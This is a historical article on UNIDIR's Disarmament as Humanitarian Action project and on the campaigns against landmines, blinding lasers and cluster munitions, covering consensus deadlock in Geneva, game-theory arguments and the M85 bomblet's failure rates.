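# UNIDIR's "Disarmament as Humanitarian Action" project and the campaigns against cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

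## Stalled disarmament talks and the landmine ban, 1995–2004

Disarmament as Humanitarian Action was a research project of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a Geneva institute that has studied arms and security since 1980. It began in late 2004 under John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat who had also worked at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Borrie's team asked why multilateral arms talks had achieved so little over the previous decade, and what negotiators could learn from the main exception, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Supporters of that treaty had started from the harm mines did to people and asked armies to justify keeping them. Campaigners later used the same approach against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosive submunitions over an area, and then against autonomous weapons, which,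 once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

Most of the stalled talks took place in Geneva, and most ran by consensus, so any participating state could block a decision by objecting.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the biological weapons talks

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is a standing body for negotiating disarmament treaties. In 2004 it had 66 member states and could admit new ones only if every existing member agreed. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure requires consensus. *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (Borrie and Martin Randin, 2005) explains that members have read the rule as covering procedure as well as substance. Each year the CD has to adopt a programme of work before it can negotiate anything, and it also has to renew its committees' mandates, so a single member can stop a negotiation before it starts. The presidency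 passes to another country every four working weeks, in alphabetical order, which leaves a president little time to broker a deal. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) could do little more than watch the formal sessions from the public gallery.

From 1998 the members of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) could not agree on a programme of work. The United States wanted to negotiate only a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. China, concerned about American plans for missile defence, also wanted negotiations on preventing an arms race in outer space. In 2002 five ambassadors proposed a compromise with four committees, of which only the one on fissile material would negotiate; the committee on outer space would "deal with" its subject. China insisted on stronger wording until August 2003, when it accepted a formula that only left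 open the possibility of negotiating. The United States then announced a review of its own policy, and reported in July 2004 that a fissile material treaty could not be effectively verified. At the beginning of 2005 the CD still had no programme of work.

Borrie and Martin Randin attributed the deadlock mainly to a handful of states whose priorities had diverged and who were comfortable with inaction, though the project later looked for causes in negotiators' habits as well. The consensus rule made it easy to block an agreement, but other states could sometimes get around a block. In 1996, when the CD failed to reach consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a group of states took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

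Talks on biological weapons failed more dramatically. A 1972 convention bans these weapons but has no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, for one, ran a secret programme despite it. From 1995 a group of member states, again working by consensus, negotiated a verification protocol. After 24 sessions the draft and its associated documents ran to nearly 600 pages. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the whole effort in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would do little to deter cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

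Borrie and Martin Randin do not attribute the protocol's failure to the United States alone, since the other states could have carried on without Washington. The rules of the convention's review conference that November allowed a vote, but nobody called one. Countries with large life-science industries did not want inspections that the United States, which had the largest such industry, had refused. After years of dilution, few delegations thought the draft very robust. Some governments had never wanted a protocol, and now they could blame the Americans for its absence.

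### The CCW and the ban on blinding lasers

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework, with general provisions in the main treaty and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. The first three protocols covered weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties can add protocols by consensus, so one objector can block rules on a new weapon, but the parties can then set that weapon aside and go on with another. They had set cluster munitions aside from the beginning. Thirteen states proposed banning them in the 1970s, along with landmines, but the 1980 treaty did not deal with them specifically, as the UNIDIR researcher Rosy Cave recounts in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006).

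The parties opened their first review conference in Vienna in September 1995, chiefly to strengthen the mines protocol. They first agreed to ban blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, traces the idea to 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC convened four meetings of experts. At one, the experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blinded than dead.

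As late as January 1995 the United States opposed any protocol on blinding lasers. Two products then changed the debate. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, marketed a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. In the United States, a rifle-mounted laser that could blind permanently at up to a kilometre was close to production. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. The parties adopted a ban on 13 October.

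Consensus required a narrow text. The ICRC had proposed to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer only of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it exempts incidental blinding by lasers used for other purposes, such as finding the range of a target. Goldblat points out in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that the protocol does not outlaw production, and rates the military usefulness of these weapons as limited, which presumably made them easier to give up. When the protocol entered into force in July 1998, the ICRC said in a press release that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield for the first time since they prohibited exploding bullets in 1868 (*Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998).

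### The Ottawa Process

The harm caused by mines was already documented. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, Coupland and Korver (1991) reviewed a year's records from two ICRC war hospitals, covering 757 patients. They found three patterns of injury, depending on whether the patient had stepped on a buried mine, been hit by fragments from a mine that exploded nearby, or been handling a mine when it exploded. Survivors who had stepped on a mine fared worst. The 201 patients in this group had 210 amputations of a foot or leg and averaged 4.6 visits each to the operating theatre, and about three-quarters needed blood. In one of the hospitals, about 30 per cent of all mine patients were non-combatants, which the study defined as women, boys under 16 and men over 50.

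Hospital records understated the problem. Fewer than one in a hundred of these patients died, a sign that the most badly injured never reached a surgeon. In March 1994 a team from Physicians for Human Rights surveyed households in two areas of Mozambique. It found rates of injury and amputation several times higher than hospital data suggested, and 48 per cent of the casualties had died. Civilians made up 68 per cent of the victims, according to *Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique*. Such evidence influenced the campaign against mines. Much later, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices* called Coupland and Korver's study an important basis of that campaign.

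Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, had launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Some governments acted unilaterally, with the United States suspending exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992 and Belgium banning the weapon outright in March 1995. The CCW parties did much less. After failing to agree on mines in Vienna, they reconvened twice in 1996 and on 3 May adopted an amended protocol prohibiting anti-personnel mines that ordinary equipment cannot detect. This prohibition had a grace period that, according to Goldblat, could exceed a decade, and armies could still use detectable mines within certain restrictions. The protocol's definition also left a loophole because it covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode on contact with a person. The ICRC feared that governments would claim another primary purpose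 for mines they wanted to keep.

More than 40 states already supported a total ban. As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation invited them to Ottawa to plan one. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation to the final negotiations, describes the Ottawa meeting in October 1996. Fifty governments took part and 24 more observed. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Nobody had yet drafted the treaty, and the invitation surprised the governments present. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the landmine campaign backed it at once.

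Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, and a core group of governments from several regions began meeting informally to advance the work. In February 1997, 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna. In April, 121 met in Bonn to discuss verification. Some wanted a detailed inspection regime like those in arms control treaties. Others sided with the ICRC, which held that a clear prohibition mattered more and that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no inspectors. In Brussels in June, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban.

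Only governments that supported that declaration could vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The rules there let a two-thirds majority decide matters on which delegates could not reach consensus. The United States wanted several exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula and another for anti-personnel mines inside mixed weapons systems, and the conference also discussed letting states defer their obligations for a period. In a CCW meeting, such demands might well have become conditions for any agreement, but in Oslo the United States had to persuade the other states and could not. It withdrew its proposals at the last minute, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, ahead of schedule.

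The treaty bans its parties from ever using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though badly affected countries can request more time for clearance. The drafters also removed the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Maslen and Herby (Cave gives 122), and it entered into force in March 1999. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

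Factors besides procedure helped produce the landmine ban. Maslen and Herby give much credit to the conference's South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and to the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Anti-personnel mines were also a fairly easy target. Cave notes that even their keenest defenders did not treat them as weapons of central military importance. But negotiating among willing states meant that China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed outside the treaty, and they continued to justify their mines as militarily useful.

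### The protocol on explosive remnants of war

The landmine treaty made the CCW seem outmoded to many humanitarian groups and to some of the governments that had led the Ottawa Process. The CCW's parties soon had a chance to change that view. After the 1999 war in Kosovo, unexploded ordnance, including cluster bomb submunitions, proved more dangerous to civilians than many had expected. In September 2000 the ICRC convened diplomats and military experts in Nyon, Switzerland, and proposed a new CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war (ERW), which are munitions left unexploded or abandoned after fighting. The parties set up an expert group in December 2001, agreed a year later to negotiate, and adopted the protocol in November 2003.

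This was fast by the standards of the time, and Borrie and Martin Randin count it as a success that owed much to the field experience of NGOs, UN agencies and the ICRC. The protocol's content was modest. It requires parties to a conflict to clear ERW, warn civilians and exchange information, but phrases such as "where feasible" soften many of these duties. It imposes no firm duties on munitions already in the ground, makes measures to improve the reliability of munitions voluntary, and restricts no weapon. The United States had been particularly wary of any rule that might make the users of munitions legally liable for duds. More than a year after the protocol's adoption, only a handful of states had joined, none of them a major military power.

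Cave is harsher, arguing that the humanitarian language of the talks helped hide that the parties were dealing only with the uncontroversial part of the problem, the clean-up. They left specific rules on cluster munitions for later discussions, which had produced nothing by the end of 2004. Discussions on anti-vehicle mines had also produced nothing by then. Armies valued both weapons more than they had valued anti-personnel mines, and under the consensus rule this was enough to block agreement.

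### Human security and UNIDIR's first meetings

Two ideas from this period shaped what UNIDIR did next. One was human security, which the UN Development Programme brought to prominence in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. It extends the traditional concern with a state's safety from other states to the safety of individuals and communities from any threat. Borrie conceded in the project's 2005 volume that diplomats had never settled what the term should mean in practice, but saw no need to choose between state and human security, since states are responsible for protecting their citizens.

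The other was the humanitarian approach to weapons, which means judging a weapon by what it does to people and communities, with evidence from those who treat its victims, clear it from the ground or live with its effects. Human Rights Watch, in *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, traces the related term "humanitarian disarmament" to the landmine campaign's Nobel Prize, but the motive is older. Revulsion at the gas casualties of the First World War helped produce the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas as a weapon. Borrie, who recounts this in the 2006 volume, adds that gas had by then proved to have little strategic value, and sees humanitarian and military arguments as similarly aligned on mines.

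UNIDIR first tried to apply these ideas to other fields in October 2000, at a twentieth-anniversary discussion it held in New York with the UN's disarmament department. The record, *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (Jessen-Petersen, Griffiths and Forsberg, 2001), opens with the view of UNIDIR's director, Patricia Lewis, that one explanation for the lack of progress was that governments and civil society had lost sight of what weapons do to human beings. Most of the speakers came from outside the disarmament field. Soren Jessen-Petersen of the UN refugee agency described armed groups taking hold in refugee camps. Martin Griffiths, who ran the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, called relations between aid organisations and disarmament experts "at best, patchy", and urged aid organisations to learn from the landmine campaign by choosing aims they could achieve and explain. Randall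 Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, argued for treating nuclear disarmament as humanitarian action too.

Griffiths's centre co-organised a second conference, "Disarmament, Health and Humanitarian Action: Putting People First", in 2002. Lewis came to think that such appeals could not restart negotiations on their own, and that diplomats wanted better tools for the talks they were in. Norway agreed to pay for a project to develop them. Borrie and three other speakers presented its basic ideas to disarmament and humanitarian experts at a half-day meeting in Geneva on 3 November 2004.

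## What the UNIDIR project argued, 2004–2008

The Netherlands later joined Norway in funding Borrie's project, which produced four books. The first, which Borrie and Martin Randin edited in 2005, examined why negotiations stall. Their second, in 2006, looked for lessons in the talks on mines, explosive remnants of war and small arms. *Thinking Outside the Box in Multilateral Disarmament and Arms Control Negotiations* (Borrie and Martin Randin, 2006), published later that year, drew on game theory and ideas from physics. A fourth book followed in 2008. The contributors included diplomats, a war surgeon and campaigners such as Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who later worked against autonomous weapons. Borrie later wrote a history of the cluster munition ban.

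### "Political will" and the community of practice

When talks fail, diplomats often blame a lack of political will. In the 2005 volume, Borrie compared this to attributing the day's weather to the forces of nature, which is true but uninformative. Some participants at the project's first meeting added that the explanation tends to be circular, because if observers can detect political will only by its effects, they cannot use it to explain those effects. Others disagreed, and thought that methods hardly matter when every government wants a result.

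Borrie's other complaint was that blaming a lack of will always means blaming some government for choosing to let the talks fail. He thought that some of what goes wrong in negotiations is nobody's choice. To study it, he proposed treating negotiators as a "community of practice", which the discourse scholar Ron Scollon defined as people who over time share social practices directed at a common purpose. These include formal practices, such as rules of procedure, and informal ones, such as off-the-record lunches and ways of getting away from a dull colleague at a reception. Diplomats carry these habits from one negotiation to the next and rely heavily on precedent, so the same flaw can appear in several forums without anyone having planned it.

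The book's best example is regional groups. States set them up decades ago to exchange information and share out official posts, but in some forums they became caucuses with positions to defend. In the biological weapons talks, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway supported routine visits to laboratories and other facilities. Other members of the Western Group, especially the United States and Britain, pressed them to drop this for the sake of group unity, which weakened the inspection regime that the talks were supposed to produce. Martin Randin and Borrie borrowed the term "exaptation" from evolutionary biology to describe a feature that serves a purpose it did not evolve for. They compared other working practices, whose purpose nobody could remember, to junk DNA. They advised asking whether somebody had designed each practice for a good reason, and whether that reason still held.

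Borrie thought negotiators also tended to break a problem into parts and hand the parts to specialists. This worked well for counting tanks, warheads or toxic chemicals, but less well for small arms, because the same rifle does different damage in different societies, depending on poverty, insecurity and who else is armed. Biological weapons posed a similar difficulty because much of the equipment for making them has peaceful uses. Listing forbidden items therefore achieves little, and the user's intent matters more.

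### Six negotiations compared

To find out whether working methods affect results, Martin Randin and Borrie compared the Conference on Disarmament and the talks on biological weapons and explosive remnants of war with three negotiations outside arms control. Those three negotiations had produced a UN convention on the rights of migrant workers, the UN climate convention and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

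| Talks | Leadership | Vote as a fallback | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CD, from 1998 | New president every four working weeks | No | None | No programme of work by early 2005 |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Elected chair | Only at the review conference | Review conference, late 2001 | Collapsed |
| ERW protocol, 2002–2003 | Chosen coordinator | No | Annual meeting, November 2003 | Adopted |
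| Migrant workers, 1979–1990 | Elected chair | No | None | Adopted after almost 11 years |
| Climate, 1991–1992 | Elected chair | Yes | Rio conference, June 1992 | Adopted |
| Tobacco, 2000–2003 | Elected chair | Yes | Agreed timetable | Adopted |

The Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim held both kinds of leadership post in 2000. As one of the CD's presidents that year, he proposed a compromise on the programme of work that members came close to accepting in August, but they did not reach consensus. He had only four working weeks in the post. In October the tobacco talks opened in Geneva with Amorim as their elected chair. He chaired them for about a year and prepared a draft from the governments' own statements and submissions. The talks stalled over advertising and funding in March 2002, after he had left. His successor, Luiz Felipe de Seixas Correa, then wrote a text without the square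 brackets that mark disputed wording, and governments settled on a final draft in February 2003. Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate talks, had rescued them with a similar text in 1992.

Martin Randin and Borrie concluded that a chair needs time to earn the trust that such a text requires. This is plausible, but their own cases show how little a chair can do against a determined opponent. Tibor Tóth of Hungary, the elected chair of the biological weapons talks, also proposed such a text in 2001, and the United States rejected it along with everything else. A longer presidency probably would not have helped Amorim settle the quarrel between China and the United States either.

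The successful talks also had core groups, small sets of delegates who knew the subject, stayed from beginning to end and could draft between sessions. In the migrant worker talks, many Western European governments thought the Mexican chairman's first draft, in 1981, condoned illegal immigration. Experts from four states classed as Mediterranean and three classed as Scandinavian took over the drafting and gave the convention its structure. But without a deadline the work dragged on through the 1980s, and new delegates kept having to learn the subject from scratch.

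Access for non-governmental groups varied widely. The CD allowed them one joint statement a year, on International Women's Day, and a conference official had to read it out. In the climate talks they could attend plenary meetings, and they put out a widely read newsletter and helped small island states make their case. In the tobacco talks delegates sometimes invited them into informal meetings as experts. But access did not always help. One group, Infact, made consensus harder by publishing a report that named American officials with links to tobacco companies, which offended the United States and other delegations.

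A participant in the climate talks believed that the mere possibility of a vote had restrained influential countries. Martin Randin and Borrie doubted that a rule allowing votes does much by itself, because it works only if states think a vote could succeed. They were more critical of requiring consensus at every stage, which means states need it both to begin a negotiation and to finish it.

The comparison is a weak test of whether procedure affects outcomes. The project chose the three outside negotiations because they had succeeded and because participants were available to interview, so the sample was bound to make other fields look better than arms control. The project acknowledged that the sample was small, and that it would be simplistic to blame the failures on the exclusion of campaigners when the CD and the biological weapons talks faced harder problems. The contrast between the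 CD and the CCW is more informative, since both worked by consensus in Geneva and had many of the same members, yet only the CCW parties set their disputes aside and reached an agreement. But the ERW protocol required much less of the major powers than a fissile material treaty would have.

### Whether to copy the Ottawa Process

By the second volume, Borrie had noticed two opposite views of the landmine ban among people working on disarmament. Some saw the Ottawa Process as a new model of diplomacy and expected the next success to follow it, led by another coalition like the landmine campaign. Others thought it was a one-off, because mines were unusual in how clearly their harm to civilians outweighed their military benefit.

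Borrie rejected both views. The circumstances of 1997 would not recur, and Jody Williams herself had called the campaign's loose structure of independent groups a core strength, which supported adapting to the next problem. People who saw the treaty as a one-off often claimed that anti-personnel mines have no military use at all. Borrie thought this was false and made the treaty look less relevant than it was. A ban on a useless weapon would have little bearing on other weapons, but if mines had some use, many governments had given up a working weapon because of what it did to civilians.

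Rosy Cave tested the idea of a reusable model by comparing the mine negotiations with those on ERW. Both involved many of the same governments and organisations and gave prominence to humanitarian concerns, but the results were very different. When Cave wrote, 148 states had joined the mine treaty, while only 16 had ratified the ERW protocol, four fewer than it needed to enter into force.

She found several reasons for the gap. The landmine campaign was five years old when governments negotiated the mine treaty, and it grew to more than 1,000 organisations. Its counterpart, the Cluster Munition Coalition, formally launched in November 2003, the month the CCW parties adopted the ERW protocol. Governments had let the landmine campaign contribute openly to drafting the treaty, but on ERW, campaigners mostly passed their suggestions to sympathetic governments and the ICRC on the margins. "Ban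 anti-personnel mines now" was also a simpler message than a set of proposals about cleaning up after wars, and field records often combined ERW and mine casualties. Having learned from 1997, governments also paid more attention to campaigners and were less likely to be surprised by them, and some major military powers watched for any sign of a second Ottawa Process, this time on cluster munitions.

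The Ottawa Process did change how the CCW worked, which counts against the view that it was a one-off. Campaigners who had waited in the corridors during the mine protocol talks of 1995 and 1996 could now sit in on CCW sessions, and delegates learned about the problem from their field reports. But campaigners did not get the same result with their old tactics, and Cave concluded that those working on cluster munitions needed new ones. Her comparison does not show which difference mattered most, because the forum, the strength of the campaign and the content of the treaty all changed at once.

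### Cognitive diversity

The project argued that outsiders had been useful on mines because of cognitive diversity, meaning that people with different experience see a problem in different ways. Lewis wrote in the foreword to the third volume that the perspectives of mine-affected communities, deminers, medical staff and activists had been critical to the mine ban. Surgeons and deminers could tell diplomats how mines behaved in the field. Borrie quotes Don Hubert, a member of the Canadian delegation, who observed that campaigners could consistently beat military experts in argument by showing how far mine warfare in practice departed from the theory.

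Borrie also wanted outsiders to question diplomats' habits. In about ten years of following disarmament, he had seen almost three generations of diplomats pass through Geneva and New York. Few wrote down what they had learned, at least for general readers, and few had time for academic research. He thought that people in this position fall back on mandates and precedent, and that the tendency grows when nobody from outside questions it.

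The third volume drew on the kind of cognitive diversity it recommended. Aurélia Merçay, a physicist, built a mathematical model of the demand for small arms in which people's decisions depend on what others around them do. Gun ownership in the model can switch suddenly from one level to another, which helps explain how two similar societies can have very different rates of ownership. Merçay offered the model as a way of thinking about the problem and did not claim that it could make predictions. The war surgeon Robin Coupland and the statistician Nathan Taback used press reports of attacks on journalists to measure how violence affects a vulnerable group. It is unclear whether any of this work changed a negotiation, and the landmine case remains better evidence for the value of cognitive diversity.

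### The deadlock as a game

In the same book Borrie used game theory to explain why the CD was stuck and what its frustrated members could do. He described two games in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each player scores between 0 and 3 points depending on the outcome.

| Outcome for one player | Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects while the other cooperates | 3 | 3 |
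| Both cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Borrie modelled China and the United States as players in a game called Deadlock. Each player always does better by defecting, scoring 3 points instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect, and both prefer this to mutual cooperation, so a mediator has nothing to offer them. Each would like the other to give way, but neither minds the stalemate enough to compromise. Borrie treated the whole CD as a two-player game because he expected any other reluctant state to yield if these two agreed. He thought this had happened in 1998, when the CD briefly adopted a programme of work.

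The members who wanted to negotiate were in something closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means starting work outside the CD and defecting means staying in it. Defecting again scores higher whatever the others do, but if everybody defects, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if everybody cooperated. A government that proposed outside talks and found no followers would get nothing, and could expect to anger Washington and Beijing. This was a realistic fear. In 2005 Mexico, Brazil, Canada, Kenya, New Zealand and Sweden circulated a draft UN resolution to set up negotiating bodies in Geneva on the CD's blocked subjects, with the subjects returning to the CD if it ever agreed on a programme. The five recognised nuclear powers put pressure on the sponsors and possible supporters, and the draft never came to a vote.

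The players can escape the dilemma if they meet repeatedly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the consistent winner was a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, but the players don't know this in advance. With Borrie's numbers, two players who always defect get 10 points each. A Tit-for-Tat player against a defector loses the first round, defects from then on and ends with 9, so a single newcomer does worse than the defectors around it. But two Tit-for-Tat players get 20 points each against each other. If there are so few Tit-for-Tat players that defectors still meet almost only other defectors, Tit-for-Tat does better than defection when more than one in eleven of its games is against another Tit-for-Tat player. In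 a one-round game, the share would have to be more than half.

Cooperation can therefore spread from a small cluster, provided its members deal mainly with each other and expect to go on doing so. Borrie argued that the CD's rules prevent this, because one defector can cancel everyone else's cooperation. He proposed that willing states negotiate outside the conference. The mine treaty was his main evidence that a cluster can also influence the states that stay out. Within nine years it had more than 150 parties. The major powers that stayed out in 1997 had still not joined, but the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines had largely stopped. Borrie expected some powers to take part in outside talks anyway, if only to influence them. He also thought that insisting on having everyone could be a mistake. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified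 it, so the few that refuse can block it.

The argument depends on pay-offs that Borrie chose himself, and he granted that game theory has limits. It also fits mines better than fissile material. Many of the states that joined the mine treaty gave up mines they owned, but most of the governments likely to start talks on fissile material had already renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. A production ban among them would therefore have restricted few countries that made the material for bombs. Borrie called it iniquitous that the nuclear powers would at first escape the new rules, but he still thought such a treaty worth having because it would help stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries.

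### Major powers' interests and the limits of the approach

This argument may overstate the importance of procedure. The CD completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why the CD later achieved nothing. The more obvious explanation is that the major powers stopped wanting the same things. Martin Randin and Borrie conceded this about the CD in the 2005 volume, and in the third volume Borrie called conflicting interests "key" to the wider lack of progress.

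He answered that interests were only part of the explanation. States that could not agree in the CD were cooperating elsewhere, for instance in the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. He took this as proof that governments still cared about security and were pursuing it through other channels. But the initiative was a coalition of states that already agreed with Washington, so its success is what someone who believes interests come first would expect. The project's answer is stronger where it concerns the CD's other members. Two powers may be unable to agree under any rules, but the rules determine whether their disagreement also stops the other sixty or so members from negotiating. Those members can negotiate elsewhere, though the two powers may not join the resulting treaty.

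The project's papers made fairly modest claims about what humanitarian arguments could do. Borrie presented them as a supplement to national security, which he expected to remain central for as long as states do. He had taken part in meetings under the mine treaty and in the drafting of a 2001 UN programme on small arms, and he was not convinced that talk of human security had moved any negotiator who was not already sympathetic. He did credit it with helping donors and mine-affected countries see the problem in the same way, which made it easier to raise money for clearance and assistance.

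He also saw that the landmine campaign had an advantage other campaigns might lack. Its evidence came from the weapon's widespread use, which had given surgeons thousands of patients to study and left many former military engineers clearing mines for a living. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have been used much less, and governments guard the technical details, so nobody can assemble a comparable public record of the harm. For biological weapons, Borrie pointed to a different approach, the ICRC's 2002 appeal to governments and scientists to prevent the hostile use of biotechnology. The appeal borrowed its methods from public health, which aims to reduce a risk before anyone falls ill.

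## The cluster munition ban and the start of the autonomous weapons campaign, 2003–2013

Cluster munitions, unlike biological weapons, had left a record of harm that campaigners could document, and the Cluster Munition Coalition began pressing governments to act in late 2003. The CCW was then the only forum discussing the weapon, and for the next three years its parties would not negotiate on it. In 2007 and 2008 a group of governments negotiated and agreed a ban outside the CCW. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) gives the fullest account of the process. Borrie drew on about 90 interviews and on his own notes from the many meetings he attended, and he had informally advised some of their organizers. Norway, which led the effort, paid for the book.

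### Why the CCW did not act

Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States possessed cluster munitions, opposed strong rules on them and could block a negotiation under the consensus rule. Governments that wanted to keep the weapon argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient if armies obeyed them, and that modern cluster munitions left few unexploded bomblets. Other delegations had no practical way to check the second claim during meetings in Geneva.

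The legal argument gained support in March 2006 from a survey of the CCW's parties by the Australian lawyer Timothy McCormack. He concluded that existing rules were adequate if states implemented them, and proposed voluntary guidelines because he thought a new protocol was unattainable. He told delegates that his findings did not justify inaction, but in June Britain cited them as proof that new law was unnecessary.

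At a meeting that campaigners organised in London that March, Borrie told officials from Norway and several other governments that the worst outcome of the CCW's review conference in November would be a mandate merely to keep talking. The talks would occupy everyone for years, he said, and the CCW's defenders would accuse any outside initiative of sabotaging them. He advised the officials to tell the blocking states that their governments were prepared to negotiate elsewhere. The Irish and Swedish representatives objected strongly because they did not want to undermine the CCW.

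At the November conference, twenty-five states called for an agreement to prohibit cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards. The conference instead adopted a mandate that Britain had worked out with France and six of the big possessors, which provided for one more round of expert discussion on how existing law applied. As the conference ended, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would host a meeting in Oslo to start work on a ban. The CCW's parties began negotiating in 2008, largely because of competition from Norway's initiative, but in November 2011 they failed to agree even on a weaker protocol.

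### The war in Lebanon and Norway's change of policy

Israel and Hezbollah fought for 34 days in July and August 2006. Both used cluster munitions, and Israel fired them on a massive scale in the last three days. Civilians returned to a southern Lebanon littered with hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance centre there, flew to Geneva and showed CCW delegates pictures of bomblets lying in village centres and homes and hanging from trees. Until then, even the governments calling for a protocol had mostly wanted more reliable munitions and a ban on use in populated areas, but the pictures made those measures look inadequate.

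The war sped up a policy change already under way in Norway. The coalition government that took office in October 2005 had promised international action on cluster munitions, and Belgium passed the first national ban early in 2006. But Norway's army held 53,000 artillery shells that it called "cargo ammunition" and did not count as cluster munitions. In the spring of 2006 Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, and the television journalist Tormod Strand established that the shells were cluster munitions. Many contained the Israeli-made M85 bomblet under a German designation. In June the government suspended use of the shells until it had tested them.

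### The M85

The M85 became the test case because many specialists considered it the best bomblet of its kind. The version in Norway's shells had a self-destruct mechanism, meant to set off any bomblet that did not explode on impact. British officials told the CCW in March 2005 that no more than 1 per cent of the bomblets would fail, and Norway adopted 1 per cent as the maximum failure rate for its own stock.

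| M85 with self-destruct | Share left unexploded |
| --- | --- |
| British claim, March 2005 | No more than 1% |
| British army tests, late 2005 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian tests, September 2006 | 1.11% |
| Dullum's first estimate in Lebanon, autumn 2006 | 5–10% |
| Study of strike sites in Lebanon, 2007 | About 10% |

In 2006 the Norwegian army tested the weapon under favourable conditions, firing 192 shells in excellent condition onto a prepared field of sand and gravel. Of their 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or about 1.1 per cent. Ove Dullum, a physicist at the defence research institute that ran the tests, then travelled to southern Lebanon with Østern. He at first argued to Clark that the true failure rate must be about 1 per cent, but after inspecting the ground he admitted that Clark was right.

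Dullum and Østern then wrote a full study, *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, with Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal officer. They compared the Norwegian test data with what clearance teams had found at Israeli strike sites. A shell of the type Norway tested carries 49 bomblets. It would leave about five duds at the failure rate they found in Lebanon, compared with about one for every two shells at the claimed rate.

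An exemption for "reliable" cluster munitions would have needed a maximum failure rate and a test for whether a weapon met it. The M85 had come within about a tenth of a percentage point of passing Norway's test, but its failure rate in war was about nine times as high. Governments could therefore have learned little from a pass about how many unexploded submunitions their weapons would leave behind. More realistic tests were hardly a solution. When asked why Norway did not conduct them, Dullum replied that they would give Norway an unexploded ordnance problem.

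The study covered only one weapon, the M85, in one war, and the Israeli bomblets were slightly older than Norway's. Østern's organisation was also campaigning for a ban. But Dullum had started out convinced that the ammunition was sound, and governments that had presented the M85 as the best available could hardly dismiss it as a bad example. The study did not test electronic self-destruct mechanisms, and the final treaty allowed some weapons that use them.

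### How the burden of proof moved

Forty-nine governments met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 of them promised to complete a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined. The treaty was to prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Norway deliberately kept this phrase vague so that governments with modern stocks could take it to cover only older types, and campaigners could take it to cover all cluster munitions.

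A draft for the next conference, in Lima in May 2007, still implied that some types of cluster munition would remain legal. The draft for the Vienna conference that December dropped the reference to unacceptable harm. It banned every munition that releases explosive submunitions and left three blank lines for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to propose an exception and persuade the others that the weapon was safe enough, whereas under the earlier approach critics would have had to show that each type did unacceptable harm.

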